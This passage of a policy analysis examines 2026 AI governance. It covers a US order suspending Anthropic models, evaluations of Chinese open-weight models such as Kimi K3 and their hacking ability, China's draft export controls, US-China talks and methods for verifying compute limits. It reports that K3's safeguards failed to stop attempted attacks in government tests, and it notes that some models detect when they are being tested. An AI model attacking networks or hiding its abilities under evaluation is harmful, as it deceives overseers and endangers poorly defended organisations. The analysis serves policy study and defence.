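The June order is much harder to justify on these grounds, because it took the models away from defenders too. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, while attackers kept every other model they had been using. A narrower order, limited to the countries named in the regulation, would have left allied defenders with access, although Chinese users could have evaded it through resellers, as they had Anthropic's own ban.

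Officials had reason to be cautious, because when someone first reports a way around a model's safeguards, nobody knows how much more it might unlock. The government also did not have to accept Anthropic's assurance that the problem was minor. But a pause of a few days for independent tests would have been easier to justify than 18 days. The suspension ended with a better classifier and closer cooperation with the government. Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while the model stayed in service, but it might have promised less without the pressure of the suspension.

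### Whether customers went elsewhere

The opposing argument is that customers turn to suppliers outside Washington's control when Washington can revoke their access overnight. The June order gave customers a reason to choose those suppliers, and even the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

There is less evidence that customers left because of the order. The use of Chinese models had been growing since late 2024, so its growth after June is weak evidence that the order caused it. The British and European plans came too soon after the order to have begun as a response to it, though the order may have won them more support. Legion LegalTech went to court to get Fable 5 back, which suggests that at least one customer did not think the alternatives were good enough. Six months is also a short time to judge the effect, since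 governments and large companies often change suppliers only when contracts end.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects most allies to stay and bargain for better terms, because switching to Chinese AI could leave Europe even more dependent. It predicts that Washington will offer different countries different versions of the same models, as it does with fighter aircraft, but will still be able to weaken or withdraw a model after delivery. It proposes that the United States tell allies in advance which models they will get, when it may cut them off and what protection they have. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing on the technology.

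Washington had made no such commitment public by the autumn. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework even allowed developers to share new models with foreign governments.

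## China's open-weight models and its draft export controls

Customers and criminals cut off from an American closed model can turn to open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. An American developer's restrictions on a closed model prevent misuse only until someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can download. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would cover its own largest models, but the draft would still allow their use abroad and make it easy to publish their weights.

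### How an open release ends a restriction

Suppose a developer limits a closed model to selected customers because the model can break into company networks. A criminal who can't get an account needs another model with the same ability. If every such model is closed, each developer can turn him away or close his account when it notices what he is doing. Once any developer publishes the weights of such a model, he can download a copy and run it on rented chips, and the first developer's customer checks no longer stop him.

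Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to the news site Forkast. Between those dates, British and American government testers reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

Restricting access to a closed model can remain somewhat useful after a comparable open-weight model is released, because many people lack the chips or skill to run a very large model. It can also delay that release if the other developer was relying on distillation, since a model that few people can use is harder to copy. But the time gained depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag in the capability that prompted the restriction.

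### The gap in months

Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to eight.

| Measure | Open-weight models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka's comparison of public scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Epoch AI's capability index | Average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek researchers' own estimate, October | DeepSeek's models | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's broad set of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
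| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's long simulated break-in | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of model, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of test probably matters too, because developers can prepare for well-known public benchmarks and their models may do worse on unfamiliar tests. All the measures also leave out unreleased closed models, so the gap to the best existing model is larger than the table shows.

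The gap in hacking ability has narrowed. In internal tests in 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that its newer figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Irregular, a private testing company, found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models first solved some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so about half a year later. But the strongest closed models are still clearly better at recovering from setbacks and finishing the hardest tasks.

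A developer that restricts access to a model because of its hacking ability probably has about five months before an open-weight model catches up, and somewhat longer for attacks that require many steps.

### The July assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment published on 23 July and updated in August, compared Kimi K3 with leading American models and with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The early milestones include crashing the program, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never reached the last milestone.

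The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5.

Measured in steps, K3 closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models only a month after GLM-5.2 came out. But the steps are not equally hard, and the remaining ones may be much more difficult.

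The results have several limits. Only the American models ran with their safeguards switched off. Moonshot's hosting arrangements allowed only a few tests of K3, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average step reached is more informative. The simulated network had no defenders and raised no alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gives it initial access.

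The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 lags so far in hacking. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so anyone training a model on their answers gets few good examples of attacks.

### Later releases and use abroad

The July results are for a model that Moonshot has since replaced with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

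Chinese models have spread widely, though the usual figures count downloads rather than users. An official at China's industry ministry said in July that downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That total includes downloads in China, and one company can download the same model many times, often automatically. The total also does not show how many of these models were close to the frontier.

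Chinese models handled more traffic than American ones on OpenRouter for five weeks in a row up to 7 April, according to *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势* by Zhang and Chen (2026), two analysts at a Chinese brokerage. Programmers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. The data measure actual use, but only on that service, so they exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Programmers who use OpenRouter may also care more about price than most customers do, and Zhang and Chen write that Chinese developers are willing to sell at close to cost to gain market share.

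### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which contains a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before exporting any technology in the draft.

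CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that no one may export technologies in the prohibited part of the catalogue under any circumstances. Restricted technologies need a licence. The draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. Of these 40, 23 concern AI and most of the others concern solar power.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the thresholds in the draft's annex. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

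- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The ranking test matters because Chinese developers use computing power sparingly. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took only a few per cent of 10²⁶ operations, so a much larger run could still fall below the first threshold. A developer can also keep a model under 2 trillion parameters. But a model good enough to be useful to a rival will probably rank in the top ten.

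The draft also restricts advanced AI agents, designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. It prohibits exporting models trained on what China calls its "core data" and offered as a service.

The definition of an export is as important as the thresholds. The ministry requires registration in three cases: selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. It can add other cases by notice. Exporters must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. They must also judge for themselves whether the draft covers the technology, according to the ministry's spokesperson in CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

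The spokesperson said the controls on large models would not apply when a company lets foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also outside the controls. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on machines abroad, though it could get one automatically if it used its own overseas cloud. Technology that is already public, for instance through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt.

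### What the draft does to a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the 2-trillion threshold, so it would be a restricted model regardless of its ranking or training computation. But Moonshot published its weights in July, so the exemption for public technology applies to them. A German bank could download K3 and run it on its own machines without anyone needing a Chinese licence.

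If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the bank could still use K3 over the internet without a licence, but Moonshot would need one to install the model in the bank's data centre. The exemption appears to cover only what Moonshot has published, so Moonshot could still need a licence to sell its unpublished training methods to a foreign company.

The Chinese journalist Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, applies the tests to four leading models and finds that the exemption covers all but one.

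| Model | Test it meets | Weights | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published | Exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion parameters | Published | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Top-ten ranking (1.6 trillion parameters) | Published | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion parameters | Private | Licence needed to install it abroad |

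If the draft takes effect unchanged, it will therefore do little to keep China's best existing models from anyone.

### New releases and the final catalogue

A new open release is different, because the technology is not yet public when the developer decides to publish it. Under the draft, publishing a restricted model would require a licence. The spokesperson said open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the government would usually grant as soon as a company applied.

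For now, developers only have to register. On 23 October the Chinese developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. Registration or an automatic licence wouldn't delay a release much, but either would give the ministry advance notice of each release and make it easier to hold one back if policy changed.

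The rules for hacking tools could matter more. The draft prohibits exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restricts technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The spokesperson did not say whether either rule covers a general-purpose model that can do these things. A broad reading of the ban could stop the open release of a model such as Kimi K3, which tried to write attack code despite its safeguards, while a narrow reading would cover only specialised tools. The Wassenaar members faced the same problem when they tried to define intrusion software.

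The government does not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after comments closed. For the previous revision, the ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) and put the final version into force on 15 July (ministry notice, 2025). At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in late April 2027.

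### Controls on custody and controls on use

China's draft export controls restrict who may hold a model but let foreigners use it. The American order to Anthropic in June restricted both holding and use, because, as Mayer Brown points out, it covered the models and providing access to them.

Controlling who holds a model's weights costs the exporter much less than blocking foreign use, because Chinese developers can keep earning money from foreign customers. Reuters, quoted by Token Runner, noted that the draft's exception for APIs could let them keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight. A customer that depends on a Chinese company's servers is also easier to cut off than one with its own copy of the model. But the draft would do little to prevent distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers.

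The American order took effect at once, in a letter to one company, whereas China published general rules in draft and asked for comments. China did not, however, warn exporters of the registration duty. One of the draft's thresholds, 10²⁶ operations, matches the American rule of January 2025 on closed models' weights. Unlike that rule, the draft would not loosen automatically as open-weight models improved, but the spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

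### Why Beijing acted

The spokesperson gave security as the official reason for the controls, warning that AI-generated malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure and that non-state actors or malicious groups could obtain the technology. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The prohibited items fit the security explanation, but the treatment of open releases fits it poorly, because a government worried mainly about misuse would not normally give automatic licences to publish the weights of its most capable models.

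The fear of losing companies and know-how to foreign buyers explains more of the draft. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. Manus said in August that the deal was off. The draft's registration duty covers this kind of transfer of control to a foreign owner. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks in which regulators asked leading companies how to stop Western firms from acquiring China's technology and most promising start-ups.

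China may also want to protect technologies in which it leads. CSET interprets the addition of battery technologies to China's export controls in 2025 as a sign that Beijing is confident it leads the world in them. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China now exports technology as well as importing it and has to prevent the loss of core technologies. In AI, China still trails the United States but is ahead of almost every other country.

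Beijing may also want to use the draft controls as a bargaining tool. AsiaOne describes them as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. A government can soften a draft during negotiations without repealing anything. Beijing can also offer other countries easier exports, which it has promised to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, and the draft cannot have been a response to the American rule on rented chips, which came a month later.

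The draft appears to be a compromise. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits since June, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. OODA Loop reports that they considered restricting foreigners' downloads of weights while still letting them use the services. Companies warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft kept the exception for services but dropped any firm limit on downloads. Commercial interests probably had some influence, because downloadable models are one of the main ways Chinese developers win customers abroad.

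### The argument over open release

Supporters of open release point out that a customer with its own copy can adapt the model, keep sensitive data on its own machines and go on using it if the supplier or a government withdraws the service. Open weights also allow independent research. The British and American institutes could run only a few tests on K3 while Moonshot hosted it, but anyone with enough chips can examine the published version.

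The main objection to publishing K3 is that its developer, Moonshot, loses control of it. Forkast (2026) argues that people can then strip out the remaining safeguards and run the model on isolated machines where no one can oversee its use. Losing the safeguards matters less than losing the ability to monitor users. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers' attacks, but Moonshot could have closed the account of someone using its service to attack a hospital.

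The two sides also disagree about who gains more from a powerful model. Defenders, including those in countries that American developers do not serve, can use K3 to find flaws in their own software. But attackers need only one unpatched flaw, and small organisations are often slow to install patches. K3's results suggest that these poorly defended networks are the ones it can already attack.

Developers could reduce the danger by offering a model as a service for several months before publishing its weights. Defenders would have time to use the model, and the developer could watch for misuse while it still had some control. Moonshot waited 11 days. A longer wait would preserve most of the benefits of open release, but a developer that waited alone could lose customers to a competitor that published sooner. China's licensing system could impose the same wait on every Chinese developer, unless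 it granted licences automatically.

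## American-Chinese talks and proposals for verified limits

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three summits in 2026. By early December their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had accepted a limit on the models it builds or releases. Researchers have proposed ways for each side to check that the other is keeping such a limit.

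### The Beijing summit in May

The American and Chinese governments had not formally discussed AI risks since May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China. The May talks led to an agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported for Reuters during the visit. American officials feared that such groups could use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt the financial system.

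The protocol does not appear in either government's written statement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry said only that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

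In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) calls the outcome of the summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". She finds that Washington presented it as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the relationship.

### The Washington summit in September

The first session took place during trade negotiations in the United States, shortly before President Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

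After the visit, both governments published almost the same text on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. Both texts include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The White House added that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

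Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, nobody had yet said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Even so, the channel could help in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, a prompt warning from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But Washington could send the same message during a deliberate attack, so Beijing would still want evidence.

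Neither side presented the dialogue as a step towards limits on development. President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By contrast, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

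### The Shenzhen meeting in November

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next meeting to advance the dialogue, and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect.

The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.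 More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Neither account describes a separate session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. The November exchange may just have been the presidents' own meeting, as The Korea Times had expected. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

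| Summit | Stated by both governments | Stated only by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI between the two governments | A protocol to keep the strongest models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, another exchange in November and a channel for incidents | The name "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | AI should stay under human control | Human involvement in all major military operations that use AI |

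It is hard to hold a government to a promise it has not confirmed, even if Bessent described the private discussions accurately and Beijing preferred not to publicise them. Washington had this problem in the 1990s, when it said China's promise on missile exports covered components, although the Chinese text mentioned only missiles.

### An agreement aimed at third parties

Bessent's protocol would keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. It would not stop the United States or China from building such models or give either country access to the other's. It resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers could support without opening their own weapons plants to each other.

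To have much effect, the protocol would have to cover open-weight models, because criminals can download them. The strongest American models are already closed, so Washington would mostly be asking its developers to continue as before. But Beijing would have to restrict open-weight releases, which are one of the main ways Chinese developers win customers abroad, and would probably want something in return.

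China is acquiring the legal means to restrict the publication of model weights. Its draft export controls would require a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model, so officials would only have to stop granting these licences automatically. The United States could easily check China's compliance, because anyone can see when a developer publishes a model.

### What inspectors would have to find

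Limits on what the two countries build for themselves would need much closer checks. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: preventing violations at known data centres, making sure that new chips go only to known ones, and finding existing chips that a government has hidden. They think the first two tasks would remain feasible even if dangerous models came to need much less computing power. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

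A ban on research would be harder to verify than a cap on the size of training runs. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers need more chips to confirm that a method works in large models, since many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in larger ones. A secret programme could therefore make some progress undetected, but would become easier to detect as it tested its ideas on larger models.

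### Counting chips and data centres

Inspectors could start at the factories, because TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips produced outside China. They could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. For existing chips, they would depend on governments' declarations, which they would check against sales records and through site visits.

Public information does not show where most frontier AI chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so intelligence agencies could find more. A truthful Chinese declaration would have to include smuggled chips, which Beijing might refuse to list unless Washington promised not to punish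 the buyers.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts to about 10,000 H100s. A data centre just below that size could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days. It could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several existing rules, in about nine months, so satellites alone could not enforce a cap at that level.

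Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it and cannot be in Shenzhen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new and not invasive, and site visits as established but invasive. It suggests testing such methods on export controls before relying on them for an international agreement. The remote check works only for chips that respond, however, and someone trying to cheat could disconnect the others.

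### Monitoring what the chips run

Power use and memory traffic can help inspectors tell whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, which its location does not reveal. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation to see whether they get the same result. Belfield describes another proposal, in which auditors send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

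Each side would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. China would worry that an American device could be used for spying, and the United States would worry that a Chinese device could be used to hide something. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enter and leave a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. It does not address which computations an agreement should allow or how to check that the declared ones comply.

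If monitoring left serious doubts, inspectors could require the operator to switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort because a power cut stops every chip in the building. That is technically correct, but an operator with a valuable business would resist a shutdown, and their analysis omits such commercial and political obstacles.

Monitoring also covers only the chips that inspectors know about. This matters most if an agreement restricts how people use finished models, since running one takes relatively few chips.

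### Inspecting training

Inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as regulators have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They could review the code and data for each large training run. Scher thinks looking for new methods in that code would be especially useful. A secret laboratory might develop a method on a few hidden chips, but it would need many more to train a large model with it. If the laboratory tried to use a monitored data centre for this, inspectors might recognise the method as new.

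Inspectors could also test finished models for unexplained gains in ability. Such gains would justify further questions but would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how changes in training affect a model. Some models detect when someone is testing them, and testing cannot reveal a model that its developer keeps secret.

These inspections would expose a company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher suggests that an AI system could review the code and report only violations. Both governments would then have to be sure that it had examined all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

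### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the best ways of finding secret projects. He estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance frontier AI, so a large secret project would probably have to recruit people whom foreign governments already know about. An agreement could offer informants money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, although reporting a fraudulent employer is much less dangerous than reporting a secret state programme.

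The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives international inspectors the right to interview staff. Its members can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

These methods will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research. A project that needs ten people instead of a thousand has fewer potential informants, and questioning its AI systems requires access to them.

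Intelligence agencies can look for unusual chip purchases, electricity use and hiring without the other side's consent. American-Soviet and American-Russian arms treaties prohibited interference with some monitoring of this kind. An agency may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing its source, which makes it harder to persuade other governments that a violation occurred.

| Method | Usable now? | Secrets at risk |
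|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Visits and declarations are; signal checks are new | The size and location of a country's computing power |
| Monitoring what chips run | Partly; proving that the monitoring is complete needs more research | Customers' data and details of the models |
| Inspecting training | Human auditors could start now; automated review needs more work | Training methods |
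| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Whatever the witness knows, including unrelated secrets |
| Intelligence | Yes | The sources of the side that presents the evidence |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites Brundage and colleagues, who think the most demanding audits, designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

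A cap on very large training runs is the most realistic verified limit. Inspectors could count most of the necessary chips with existing methods, while intelligence agencies looked for the rest. A cap low enough to cover small data centres, or a ban on research, would require better detection than either country can currently provide.

### A treaty on chips and an inspection agency

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would check whether each member state properly regulated its own developers. Under a separate treaty, only states that passed these checks could import the most advanced chips. The treaty would start with a registry that gave every chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips.

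The main weakness of the treaty is that China has little reason to join while the United States denies it the most advanced chips. Washington could overcome this by offering to sell those chips to data centres that accept inspection, loosening its restrictions in return for limits on both sides. It has already accepted less in return for the H200, since its current terms include a share of the revenue but no inspection of how buyers use the chips. But the offer may be losing its appeal. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China wanted to develop its own chips.

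The agency faces the monitoring dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe describe, since inspections close enough to catch cheating may expose too much. Belfield would build the agency in phases, from tests of frontier models to trial inspections of data centres. Governments could see what each step exposed before taking the next, but even the first would give outsiders some access to the models. National authorities would regulate developers, and the agency would certify the authorities' work. That might satisfy countries that trusted each other's regulators, but the United States and China don't, so each would probably want its own inspectors inside the other's largest data centres.

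### A suppliers' cartel

The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could also act without China's agreement, by tracking every chip to an approved data centre and refusing to sell to anyone outside the arrangement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that these countries could even halt production, because so few companies supply the essential parts.

Such a cartel would give China a stronger reason to replace its foreign suppliers, much as Groves's uranium monopoly encouraged a search for new deposits. Once China could make enough advanced chips itself, the cartel would lose most of its control. Supporters can reply that this will take years, since nobody can currently build a secret factory that could make frontier AI chips. The cartel could use that time to negotiate, but unless it offered China a way to join, it would only be a stricter version of the present export controls.

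### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argue that a state close to building an AI system far more capable than humans would threaten its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. The rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this should hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

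The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A government knows when a nuclear missile has hit it, but AI systems improve gradually and nobody has agreed which improvement would justify an attack. A government might therefore act too late or attack an ordinary project by mistake. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states can reduce these dangers by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and sharing more information about their projects.

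Those remedies would make sabotage safer but would bring back much of the need for verification, because a government has to know where a data centre is and what it is training to attack the right one at the right time. An inventory of data centres compiled by treaty inspectors would also help an attacker choose targets, which gives both sides a reason to refuse such an inventory. Sabotage would delay a rival but would not recover weights or methods the rival had already copied elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may discourage a government from openly racing ahead, but could also encourage it to hide and disperse its chips.

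### Whether Beijing would keep its word

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Beijing would cheat. China's record on missile exports gives this view some support. China broke its first promise within about a year, though it later stopped transferring complete missiles. This record suggests that China keeps clear promises better than vague ones, and is more likely to keep them when breaking them has consequences.

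Inspections are meant to catch cheating, so supporters of verified limits do not have to assume that China is honest. The harder objection is that the United States might not act on the violations it found. The United States took eight years to make a formal finding on China's delivery of M-11 missiles to Pakistan. A similar delay over AI could let the violator train several generations of models. An agreement would therefore need penalties that take effect quickly, such as an automatic halt to chip sales.

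American politicians disagree about whether to hold talks at all. Semafor found that their views did not divide neatly by party, and that some who saw value in talks were wary of trusting China. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

### The Chinese case against American limits

Many Chinese commentators see American controls as an attempt to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race. They also expected it to tighten its controls further, which it did in November. Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a similar complaint more diplomatically, saying that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*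 (2026).

Bessent gave these critics some support in May when he said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". In the same week Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she favoured mutual exchanges on testing and incidents but warned against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models and scientific contacts.

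The American controls that deny China advanced chips limit only one side, so they are not mutual restraint. They may still be justified, since American officials can argue that they are a reasonable response to military competition and unauthorised copying.

The two governments also disagree about global rules for AI. Wang said in October that the two countries should discuss globally applicable standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month later in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's position commits it to little, since it has not offered inspections or a limit on its own models.

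An equal limit on both countries could still favour the one that is ahead. Gan's model suggests that a pause in development would last longer if it also stopped the growth in chips. But American developers have far more chips, so a freeze would preserve their advantage. China would probably demand a higher ceiling for itself or a reduction in the American stock. Either demand would require the Trump administration, which wants to preserve the American lead, to accept a smaller one.
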